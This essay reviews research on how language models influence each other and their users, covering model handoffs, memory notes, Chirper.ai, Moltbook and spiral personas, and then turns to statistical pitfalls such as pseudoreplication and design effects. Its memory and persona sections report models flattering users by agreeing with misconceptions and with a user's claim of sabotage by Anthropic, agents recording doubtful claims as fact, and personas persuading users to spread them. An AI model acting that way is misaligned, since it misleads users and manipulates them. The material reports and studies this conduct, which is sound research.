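Switching models made a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 72 handoffs in one test and 18 of the 72 in the other, compared with about four expected by chance. On the passage questions, scores changed by up to about 4 points out of 100. The last model sometimes stuck with earlier answers instead of checking the passage, which was still in its context. On the formatting test, the changes ranged from −8 to +13 percentage points, with the largest gain when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The formatting score also depends on how well the first model met the early requirements, so the passage questions are the cleaner test of influence.

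As in Tian's study of style, a formula with one term for the earlier model and one for the later model explained most of the variation (70% and 74% in the two tests). A model's influence on others was moderately consistent between the tests (correlation about 0.6). Its susceptibility was much less consistent (about 0.2), which is another reason not to call a model impressionable based on one kind of conversation.

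A new model can also take over its predecessor's way of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents sequences of related tasks, such as buying several products that had to fit together, and changed the model between sessions. For each habit, such as the length of search queries, they calculated

shift = (v_mixed − v_own) / (v_source − v_own)

where v_own is the new model's average with its own history, v_source is the earlier model's average and v_mixed is the new model's average with the earlier model's history. A shift of 0 means that the new model keeps its habit, and 1 means that it fully adopts the other's.

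In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5 27B normally mentions the budget and checks its choices more often than the smaller Qwen3.5 4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, the larger model did so almost as rarely as the smaller one. When the smaller model inherited the larger model's history, its success rate on the remaining shopping tasks was about 35 percentage points higher.

A stronger model's history also contains better purchases, which could help its successor even if the successor's habits don't change. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects shrank but kept the same pattern. Matched runs can still differ in which products the agent bought or what it found out, so the change in habits is better established than its contribution to the scores. The histories also included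 the earlier model's private reasoning, which bots in a shared channel don't normally see from each other.

### What summaries and notes preserve

Choi and colleagues found that habits carried over much less when a summary replaced the original history. This helped the large Qwen model when it followed the small one (it completed an average of 29.9% of tasks, compared with 23.7% with the full history), but hurt the small model when it followed the large one (14.7%, compared with 28.6%).

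Claims can survive this kind of compression better than habits do, and can even gain authority from it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a user make a doubtful claim to an agent in a first chat. They then deleted the chat and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so that only the agent's own notes could carry the claim over. In one case, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and called the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded Sentimental Archiving as the user's preferred method. Later, when asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalog every item.

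Across sixteen models and two agent programs, answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had. The agents chose what to save, so the gap in reliance is not purely an effect of the notes. An agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to use it even without a note. Better evidence comes from an intervention with one model, MiniMax M3, in which a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced reliance on it to the level of runs without a note.

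Notes may also leave out the part of a conversation that would have corrected them. In Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues' *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models using one of three memory systems agreed with users' misconceptions up to 40% more often than models that had the same conversations in their context. This is probably because the memory systems extracted snippets of what the user had said and dropped the surrounding corrections.

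Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with real users. They collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 students and asked models for personal advice with and without this material. A profile distilled from the conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Artificial conversations unrelated to the user also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable, so a longer context can have this effect without any information about the person.

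Stored text can influence a model only when it is put back into the model's context. According to Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), three agents on Discord made 707 edits to their text files in 22 days, including 71 to their main memory files. These counts don't show how much of the stored text the agents later used. Asterisk reports that the agents in the AI Village keep exhaustive records but fail to go back to them.

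### A user whose sessions grew more conspiratorial

Minton (2026), in *CAAC*, describes a case in which stored memory may have reinforced itself from one session to the next. The podcast host Eric Weinstein posted exchanges in which Claude agreed that Anthropic was sabotaging his account with hidden instructions. Minton argues that Claude had given in to Weinstein's frustration and suspicion in an earlier session, and that the memory feature then condensed this into a note that Claude treated as established fact in the next session. Claude would then have needed less pressure to go further in each new session.

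The experiments on memory make every step of this loop plausible, but this case can't confirm it. Minton had no access to the stored notes and infers that the memory feature was on ("almost certainly"). The user chose which exchanges to post. An angry message might also have produced the same agreement in a fresh context. Another Claude session called the claims implausible when Minton showed it the post, but that session differed both in its memory and in how the user put the question.

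One could test this explanation by sending the same opening message many times with the user's stored notes, with notes about a different person, and with no notes. If only the user's own notes increased Claude's agreement, their content would be the cause. If a stranger's notes also increased it, the change would be closer to the general drift that Jain and colleagues saw with artificial conversations. The user's notes would still contain two influences, the user's suspicions and an earlier Claude session's agreement with them. Separating these would require a fourth condition, in which the notes keep the user's statements but omit Claude's replies.

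## Why models can resemble each other without contagion

Two models in a conversation can sound alike for reasons other than reading each other's messages. They may have been trained on the same text, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. They may share a prompt or be answering the same person. Someone may also have put them in one channel because they were already alike. These possibilities make it hard to tell why two models agree. For example, when two Claude sessions both agree with a suspicious user, the second may have picked up the first one's agreement from stored notes, or both may have reacted alike to the same angry messages.

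### What models have in common before they meet

Developers train most large models on much of the same web text, so different models can learn the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. If all their errors come from the same misleading web pages, both will be wrong on the same 20%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that real models' errors overlap a lot. Some of this overlap may come from trick questions that would mislead unrelated models too.

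A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it released versions of Qwen and Llama trained on text from its R1 model. Its V3 model, released a month earlier, often introduced itself as ChatGPT, even in fresh contexts with no messages from other models. V3 could have learned the name from the many ChatGPT replies on the web, so this doesn't prove deliberate distillation. Distillation can also pass on traits that a reader wouldn't notice in the text. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model that preferred owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Such transfer failed when the two models came from different base models.

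Agents can also resemble each other because they run on the same software. Most agents on Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents post, run on a program called OpenClaw, and *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces recurring patterns in their posts to the way this program assembles their context. A shared history can also make models more alike. The coding session that Ding and colleagues used made most of the models less reserved, although none of them read another's answers.

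*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that the average similarity between comments in the same discussion was 0.225 for people on Reddit, 0.321 on Moltbook, and 0.458 when a single model played many personas. The higher figure for a single model is consistent with shared weights making comments alike. But the Moltbook threads covered different subjects from the Reddit ones and often turned to AI identity, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference between the two sites comes from the models.

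### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied a general form of this difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991). An endogenous social effect exists if people become more or less likely to do something depending on how common it is in their group. An exogenous effect depends instead on who the group's members are. A bot shows an endogenous effect if it becomes technical because the others write technical messages, and an exogenous effect if it becomes technical because its prompt lists the others as programmers.

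Manski asks whether data on behavior alone can reveal an endogenous effect. For a channel with two models, a simple version of his equation is

y = a + γz + βȳ

where y is the share of a model's messages that contain an emoji and ȳ is the average share in its channel. The prompt is casual (z = 1) or formal (z = 0), γ is the prompt's direct effect, β is the influence of the channel, and a is a baseline. If both models have the same prompt, they have the same y, which is also the average, so

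ȳ = (a + γz) / (1 − β)

Suppose the two models use emojis in 20% of messages in a formal channel and 60% in a casual one. At least two explanations fit these figures exactly.

| Explanation | Both prompts formal | Both prompts casual | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (a = 0.2, γ = 0.4, β = 0) | 20% | 60% | 20% and 60% |
| Strong influence (a = 0.1, γ = 0.2, β = 0.5) | 20% | 60% | 30% and 50% |

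More messages from the first two channels would never help us decide between them, because the prompt and the channel always change together. Manski calls this the reflection problem, since the group's average reflects its members' own behavior. The mixed channel solves it here if the equation is right and the prompts were assigned without regard to how the models already behaved.

Manski also proves that a researcher who doesn't know which group influences each person can't infer the groups from people's behavior, or even tell whether there is any influence. For language models, this information is available if the software records what each model received.

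### Why the order of messages is not enough

A chat log also shows who wrote first, which an average does not. But even if one bot regularly takes up a subject after another has raised it, this doesn't establish influence if the two could have been connected because of some hidden similarity. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form connections. It is confounded with contagion when both can produce the same pattern in the data.

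*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) opens with the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may be copying Joey, they may have become friends through a shared love of thrills (homophily), or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them (a shared environment). The paper describes homophily and shared environments as nearly always present in social networks.

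The same thing can happen with two bots. Suppose that half the agents on a forum have system prompts that give them a taste for mysticism. These agents mention spirals on 40% of days, and the others on 2%. Agents follow only their own kind, and no agent influences another. If bot B follows bot A, then B mentions spirals with a probability of 38% on the day after A did, but only 16% on the day after A did not. A's message predicts B's because it reveals something about A's prompt, and therefore about B's:

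B's message today ← B's prompt → B follows A ← A's prompt → A's message yesterday

The arrows point from causes to effects, and no arrow leads from A's message to B's. Taking B's past behavior into account doesn't remove the problem. Among days when B had also said nothing about spirals the day before, the probabilities are still 37% and 12%.

If person B follows person A but A doesn't follow B, A's past behavior can predict B's better than B's predicts A's, even when neither influences the other. Some researchers have treated this asymmetry as evidence of influence, reasoning that only influence would produce it, but Shalizi and Thomas found it in a simulated network without any influence. It can arise when the people who are followed differ systematically from their followers.

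By their proof, a researcher can still separate contagion from similarity by observing every trait that affects the behavior, or every trait that affects who connects with whom. This is close to impossible with people, but much easier with language models, because the operator can record the weights, the prompt and any stored notes. A researcher can also compare B with a third agent that is as similar to B as A is, but whose messages B has never read. Any extra resemblance between B and A is then better evidence of contagion.

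### Similar agents on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network like X on which every account is a language model agent. Most agents start with a short character description, called a backstory, and the software repeatedly prompts them to choose an action, such as posting or following another agent. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They found both homophily and signs of social influence.

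Hashemi and Macy found fairly direct evidence of homophily. They averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and compared agents at the moment one began to follow another. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, and the new connection could not yet have made them similar.

Connected agents became more alike the longer they were connected, with similarity growing about sixfold in a year, which suggests influence. The same happened among 4,805 agents without backstories, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation. But the agents may have shared a model. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that Chirper.ai ran on ChatGPT at the time, and Hashemi and Macy found that posts resembled the agents' backstories less and less. If the agents were all drifting back to ChatGPT's usual style and subjects, any two would have become more alike, whether or not they were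 connected. Comparing agents with and without backstories doesn't test this, because the test requires pairs of agents of the same age that never followed each other. Agents could also unfollow, so the connections that lasted a year may have been between the most compatible pairs.

Two of their other findings have the same ambiguity. Software for detecting machine-written text recognized the posts more easily over time, which Hashemi and Macy take to suggest that agents reinforced each other's style. Drift toward ChatGPT's default style would also make the posts easier to recognize. The two researchers also predicted an agent's political leaning better from its backstory and its neighbors' posts and opinions than from its backstory alone (an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 69.2 instead of 64.2). As in the example of the two bots, neighbors can reveal an agent's hidden traits without influencing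 it. The study therefore shows homophily but can't separate influence from a common cause, and Hashemi and Macy call it descriptive rather than causal.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, made a stronger attempt with data from the same site. GPT-4o mini scored each agent's posts every week from 0 (masculine language) to 100 (feminine). The researchers then modeled the weekly change in an agent's score:

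change = φ × own last score + γ × average last score of those it follows + agent constant + week constant + noise

The agent constant removes lasting differences between agents, such as their backstories, and the week constant removes changes that affect everyone equally. A positive γ means that agents move toward those they follow. γ was clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48 of the year. A second version of the model, designed to account for homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect, gave the same result for those weeks. Homophily appeared earlier, in the first eight weeks, when a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new connection by 17.5%.

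This is better evidence of influence, but the constants can't remove a cause that changes over time and affects connected agents more than others. For example, the site ran several language model variants and changed some of them around July 2023. That change is unlikely to have caused this result because it came months before weeks 33 to 48, but a later change that affected only some agents could have produced it.

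### Do agents on Moltbook adapt to each other?

Two studies of Moltbook looked for lasting influence and found little. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the test was whether an agent's posts become more like a post it has commented on. For each comment, the researchers compared the agent's 20 posts before it with the 20 after:

influence = similarity of later posts to the target − similarity of earlier posts to the target

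The researchers did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, in case all the agents were turning to the same news. Both sets of results centered on zero and largely overlapped. Votes had no visible effect either, since agents moved no closer to their own popular posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores.

These results are evidence against a large and lasting effect of commenting. They provide little evidence about the comment itself, which the agent wrote with the other post in its context. Averaging over 20 posts could also hide an effect on the next one or two. Whether commenting can affect later posts depends on what the agent's software saves. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, say the agents don't appear to have explicit memory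 of their own past.

The second study covers 100 days and about 179,000 agents. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of 42 active forums and less alike in eight. Li, Han and colleagues then looked only at agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not grow more alike in any of the forums that had converged overall, so gradual adaptation is an unlikely explanation. Newcomers were already similar to their forum when they arrived. The similarity between an agent's first post and the forum's average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents close to the average also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks compared with 3.4). The researchers conclude that forums develop their own language by attracting and keeping agents that fit in.

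The gap of 0.13 in first posts may include some immediate contagion. The experiments on style show that a language model can adapt within a single reply, so an agent that receives a forum's recent posts before writing could sound like the forum from its first message. The gap may also reflect the forum's topic, since a first post in a forum about digital currency will probably discuss that subject. Agents with uninformative public profiles still showed a gap of 0.10, but their system prompts, which are not in the data, could have sent them to a particular forum.

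The lack of lasting change on Moltbook is compatible with the strong effects in laboratory handoffs, because the earlier author's text stayed in the context during the handoffs but may be gone by the next post on Moltbook. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* similarly interprets what looks like social learning as a short-lived response to the current context.

### The dispute over spiral personas

The same question arises when users carry text from one model to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes AI personas that talk about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and persuade their users to promote them. Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases. Almost no cases fitted the pattern before January 2025, and the number rose sharply that April. The great majority began with ChatGPT-4o. Users then often took the persona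 to other companies' models, sometimes because the persona suggested it. They used "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such personas, and "spores", longer texts that preserve a particular one.

A commenter replies that several models may already have tended toward spirals, and that 4o was the first to show it, perhaps because it was so agreeable. They point out that Claude's training data should have ended before the first spiral posts appeared, yet two Claude models had shown a similar "spiritual bliss" state. This is a good argument against transmission through training data, but it doesn't rule out transmission through prompts, which requires no training. Another commenter compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on hardly any information, because the other protein could already misfold that way.

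Lopez's view lies between the two. Lopez suspects that almost any model will produce a spiral persona if the user tries to get one, but that 4o was nearly alone in doing so unprompted. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half worked. Another participant posted a passage from September 2023 in which Llama 2 70B broke off its story to describe its own text generation, which suggests that at least some of the themes are older than 4o's personas. Many users were also upset to find that others had published insights they had thought were theirs alone, as one would expect if the ideas had arisen separately.

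One user condensed a persona into a "sigil", a short text that reportedly recreated it in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. This is weaker evidence of transmission than it seems, because any suitable trigger would have produced much the same persona if all four models already had the same leaning. The similarity of the cases is also weak evidence, because Lopez was looking for accounts that fitted a pattern.

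*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. The two explanations make different predictions for models whose training data ends before 2025.

| Experiment | If the seed carries the persona | If the model already leans that way |
|---|---|---|
| Replace spirals with ladders in the seed | the persona talks about ladders | it gradually returns to spirals |
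| Try seeds from ten different personas | judges can match each result to its seed | the results are largely interchangeable |
| Discuss consciousness at length without a seed | spirals are rare | spirals appear anyway |

Both explanations could be partly right. For example, a model might have a general leaning toward mystical talk, while the seed supplies the name, the symbols and the demands. The second experiment would show which details pass from one model to another. The models have to be old because many spiral texts were written to get into the training data of later ones. If a newer model brings up spirals in a fresh context, it may have learned them from 4o's published texts.

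## What counts as one observation

When the members of a channel resemble each other through contagion or a common cause, their messages are not independent pieces of evidence. The error from counting them as independent can be small or enormous, and a short calculation often gives a good estimate of its size.

### Messages, conversations and claims

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation from the unit of analysis. The unit of observation is the thing recorded, such as one reply to one question. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. If a researcher runs a model in 20 separate sessions of 50 questions and averages the results within each session, there are 1,000 observations but only 20 units of analysis. The session is a sensible unit here because the replies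 within it share a history.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how Claude 3 Opus answers one question can ask it 50 times, each time in a fresh context, and count 50 independent answers. But those answers tell them little about how Opus handles questions in general, because they all respond to the same wording. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied whether training a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave in others. The study drew 50 answers to each of eight main questions and counted each question, rather than each answer, as one observation. So answers from fresh contexts aren't independent for every purpose, and answers from models that share a channel are much less independent.

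### Leaf bags, beetles and mice

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert's *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) uses it for statistical tests of a treatment's effect in experiments where the treatment was not repeated or the repetitions were not independent. In one example, a researcher tests whether leaves rot faster in shallow water than in deep water by putting eight bags of leaves in a lake at one spot 1 meter deep and eight at one spot 10 meters deep. A significant difference would show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Comparing the messages in one channel of Claude bots with those in one channel of Gemini bots has the same weakness.

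Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used significance tests. Collecting more data from the same places doesn't help, as another example shows. A field has 52 beetles per square meter in one half and 50 in the other. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide, not knowing that it has no effect on beetles, and then tests whether the halves differ. The table compares this with a better design, in which the researcher randomly assigns small plots across the field to be sprayed or left alone.

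| Samples per treatment | False positives, two halves | False positives, scattered plots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 42% | 5% |
| 300 | 88% | 5% |

With more samples, the test gets better at detecting the existing difference between the halves, and the researcher mistakes that difference for an effect of the herbicide. Similarly, if someone gives the bots in one Discord channel a new prompt and compares 300 of their messages with 300 from another channel, even a slight difference in mood or subject between the channels will probably make the prompt appear to have a statistically significant effect.

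Treating a long log from one channel as many observations risks what Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication, which is measuring one thing on many dates and counting each date as a new repetition. Pooling several channels creates a different problem. In an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, the two plots with foxes have 63% and 56% males, and the two without have 60% and 43%. Pooling the animals gives 61% males with foxes and 44% without, a significant difference. But 227 of the voles come from the plot with 43% males, and only 16 to 35 come from each of the others. Weighting the plots equally gives averages of 59.5% and 51.5%, and two plots per treatment are too few to conclude anything from that difference. One very active thread can dominate a pooled count of messages in the same way.

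### How much a message is worth

Suppose a researcher scores each message, for example 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if not. The scores have variance σ², any two scores from the same thread have correlation r, and scores from different threads are independent. This r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between threads. It is 0 if scores from the same thread are no more alike than scores from different threads, and 1 if all the messages in a thread have the same score.

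The sum of the n scores in a thread has the variance

nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

The first term comes from the n messages themselves and the second from their n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each of which contributes a covariance of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the thread's average:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/n. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. It stays the same when the researcher averages several threads of equal length. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, attributes the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective number of observations, which is the number of independent messages that would yield an equally precise average.

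For 300 messages in three threads of 100, with r = 0.3, the design effect is

1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7

and the 300 messages are worth 300 / 30.7 ≈ 10 independent ones. The number of threads matters far more than the number of messages.

| Data, with r = 0.3 | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 threads of 100 messages | 30.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 threads of 1,000 messages | 300.7 | 10.0 |
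| 30 threads of 10 messages | 3.7 | 81 |
| 300 threads of 1 message | 1 | 300 |

However long a thread gets, it counts as at most 1/r independent messages, which is 3.3 here. The value of r depends on what the researcher measures. It is probably high for a running joke, which a thread either has or doesn't have, and lower for measures such as message length, which also depends on what each speaker is answering.

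### When the resemblance fades

The formula treats messages 1 and 100 as just as alike as messages 1 and 2. For a mood or a subject that comes and goes, it is more realistic to let the correlation fade with distance. If neighboring messages have correlation a, and messages k places apart have correlation a^k, then a message shares its information mainly with those just before and after it. For a long series, the variance of the average grows by the factor

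1 + 2(a + a² + a³ + …) = (1 + a) / (1 − a)

so N messages are worth about N(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent ones. With N = 200 and a = 0.9, this gives 200 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 10.5. (The exact figure for a series of this length is 11.)

Unlike in the previous example, a longer log keeps adding information here, because the correlation between messages fades as they get further apart. At a = 0.9, it falls to 0.35 after 10 messages and 0.12 after 20, so 2,000 messages from the same channel would be worth about 105 independent ones. A nickname that catches on permanently behaves like the constant r, while a burst of irritation behaves more like the fading a.

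An observer with only one thread can't tell how much of the resemblance between messages is permanent. To estimate a, the observer measures how far each message lies from the thread's own average, which already includes any quirk that lasts throughout the thread. Suppose a bot's persona makes it apologize in 70% of messages in this thread, but the same bot settles on 10% in other threads. The rate in the log will vary randomly around 70%, and the observer may calculate a small margin of error from that variation. That margin describes only the uncertainty about this thread, and the rates in the other threads lie far outside it.

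### Clustered standard errors with three threads

With several threads, a researcher can estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for r. The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the true value. An ordinary standard error treats messages as independent. A clustered standard error allows messages in the same thread to resemble each other in any way at all, and requires only that the threads be independent. It uses each message's deviation e from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each thread and squares the totals:

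SE² = (1/N²) Σ (sum of e within a thread)²

A clustered standard error sums the deviations from the average within each thread before squaring them. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel if the messages in a thread are independent, but they add up if the whole thread lies above the average, which makes the standard error larger.

For example, if three threads of 100 messages each have apologies in 10%, 40% and 70% of their messages, r is roughly 0.3 and the overall share is 40%. The threads' apology counts differ from the 40 expected at that share by −30, 0 and +30, so the clustered standard error is √(900 + 0 + 900)/300 = 0.14, five times the ordinary standard error of 0.028.

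Even this formula underestimates, on average, how much threads vary, because the three totals always add up to zero and so leave only two free numbers to estimate from. If thread averages follow a normal distribution, a supposed 95% interval from three threads contains the true value only about 75% of the time. An interval that allows for the small number of threads is too wide to be useful.

| Method | 95% interval around 40% |
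|---|---|
| 300 independent messages | 34% to 46% |
| Design effect, with r known to be 0.3 | 9% to 71% |
| Ordinary clustered standard error | 12% to 68% |
| Clustered, allowing for only three threads | 0% to 100% |

Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters for such methods. They warn that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin recommends alternative corrections when there are fewer than about 20 clusters and advises treating results from comparisons of fewer than five models as essentially descriptive.

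### Interference

More threads of the same kind would eventually reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't solve interference, another problem with comparing two speakers in the same chat. Interference means that one subject's outcome depends on what happens to other subjects. In a vaccine trial, for example, an unvaccinated person may stay healthy because their neighbors are vaccinated.

Normally, a treatment's effect on one subject is the difference between two outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. Suppose five bots share a channel and each has either a formal or a casual prompt. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, and a bot may behave differently in each. "The effect of the formal prompt" on one bot could mean any of 16 comparisons, one for each arrangement of the other four bots' prompts.

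Interference can hide part of a real effect. Suppose a bot instructed to be brief would write 50 words per message on its own, and the same bot without this instruction would write 200. Suppose also that in a shared chat, each bot's message length is 60% its own usual length plus 40% the other's current length. The brief bot then writes 93 words and the other writes 157. Their messages differ by 64 words, although instructing both bots to be brief, instead of neither, would shorten each message by 150.

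It can also make identical models appear to differ. Suppose two instances of one model, with the same prompt, discuss a failing project. One happens to respond to an early setback with reassurance, the other accepts it, and both continue in these roles. After 100 messages each, the first has reassured the other 80 times and the second has done so five times. A standard test that treats the messages as independent gives a probability of less than one in a trillion that a gap this large would arise by chance. The two instances did behave differently in that chat, but the gap isn't evidence of a difference between models, because both are the same model. If the researcher ran the pair again, the roles could easily be reversed.

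Comparing whole chats avoids this difficulty because it treats everything inside a chat as part of one outcome. To learn about one speaker, a researcher can use crossed designs, in which models swap places across many chats.

### Identical copies before and after thirty rounds

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) is the most direct study of whether conversation makes agents dependent on each other. Its experiment, SocCogEval, begins with eight instances of Qwen3-122B that have the same system prompt and settings. At the start, the instances can differ only in their private briefs, which are short documents that each present the task from a particular point of view.

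The instances form a committee that must divide a budget. In the "Greenfield" scenario, the budget is a $10 million community grant. In "Riverton", it is $5 million for introducing AI at a manufacturing firm. One Riverton brief stresses efficiency and technology, and the other stresses preparing and supporting the workforce. In the main condition, the eight agents form two separate groups, and each brief goes to half of the agents. Over 30 rounds, the agents talk in pairs for six turns per conversation and keep notes from one round to the next.

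Before and after, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire that has nothing to do with budgets. The answers give a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits, such as extraversion. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes,

drift = Σ |score after − score before|

which can range from 0 to 20. Zheng and colleagues average the drift over the eight agents, so each run contributes a single number. In the solo condition, each agent writes three private texts per round instead of talking, with as many calls to the model as in the conversations. This is the same kind of control that Fadel and colleagues used for opinions.

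| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and private writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

All the agents in the main comparison had briefs. Some talked between the two questionnaires, and the others did nothing. Conversation increased drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. The p values are exact because they come from every possible labeling of the runs. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of 13 runs to call "briefs only", and in Greenfield the true labels gave the largest difference, so p = 1/1,287. The analysis treats 13 runs as the observations instead of 104 agents, so it avoids pseudoreplication.

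Part of the measured drift is random variation in the answers. Agents with neither briefs nor conversation still drifted by about 1, because the questionnaire uses a setting that lets a model answer differently each time. Agents with both drifted only 0.49 more in Greenfield (p = 0.03) and 0.65 more in Riverton (p = 0.05). The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only three runs.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with a deterministic setting to remove the random variation, and the effects grew to 1.227 and 1.094. This confirms that the text added during the conversations changes the answers. But agents given only briefs had the same prompt both times, so their drift had to be zero, and any added text that changed even one answer would have counted as an effect.

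Results for eight other models were mixed. In the larger follow-up tests, conversation clearly increased drift in both scenarios for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (by 1.65 and 1.29) and Seed 2.0 mini (0.63 and 0.84), but barely increased it for GPT-4.1 mini (0.11 and 0.003). GLM 4.7 Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random even without conversation, so its results are uninformative.

### Does a shift in the average mean dependence?

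Zheng and colleagues conclude that conversation breaks the independence of the agents, so each interacting group counts as one replicate. Treating each group as one replicate is good advice, but the main result doesn't establish that conversation breaks independence. If eight separate aquariums each have a heater set to 25 degrees, heating raises their average temperature, but the tanks are still independent, because if one heater fails, the other tanks stay warm. Similarly, conversation could add 0.9 to every agent's expected drift without making one agent's drift informative about another's.

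Dependence would appear in the intraclass correlation, r, which here measures how similar drift is among agents in the same run compared with agents in different runs of the same condition. A shift that is the same in every run does not change r. The paper reports values of r, which give a design effect of 1 + 7r for eight agents, with negative correlations counted as zero.

| Scenario and condition | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Agents | Effective number |
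|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, conversation | −0.079 | 1.00 | 64 | 64 |
| Greenfield, briefs only | 0.129 | 1.91 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton, conversation | 0.034 | 1.24 | 64 | 52 |
| Riverton, briefs only | 0.043 | 1.30 | 40 | 31 |

The correlations range from −0.079 to 0.129, and Zheng and colleagues warn that counting agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. However, that factor comes from a condition in which the agents never talked. In both scenarios, the correlation was lower when the agents talked than when they didn't, although one would expect it to be higher if talking had made them dependent.

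All four values are probably mainly noise. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from five runs of eight agents would typically be off by about 0.09, and estimates from eight runs by about 0.07. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out substantial dependence. For example, the estimate of 0.034 for the Riverton conversations is compatible with a true correlation of 0.2, which would give a design effect of 2.4.

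The calculation could also miss dependence that does exist. Only 12 of the 28 pairs of agents in a run belonged to the same group, and the two groups never talked to each other, so a correlation of 0.2 within groups would show up as only about 0.09 across the run. Drift also ignores direction. If one agent becomes more extraverted and another becomes less so by the same amount, their drift is identical, so the calculation can't distinguish them from two agents that moved the same way.

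The solo runs also raise doubt about whether conversation with others caused the shift at all. Private writing increased drift over briefs alone by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three-quarters of the effect of conversation. Social runs drifted further than solo runs by 0.230 and 0.200, which points toward an extra effect of other agents, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). With so few runs, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size. However, the researchers matched the conditions on the number of calls, not the amount of text, so even a clear difference might have come from longer histories. They did not run the solo control for the other models, so the same question remains open for those models.

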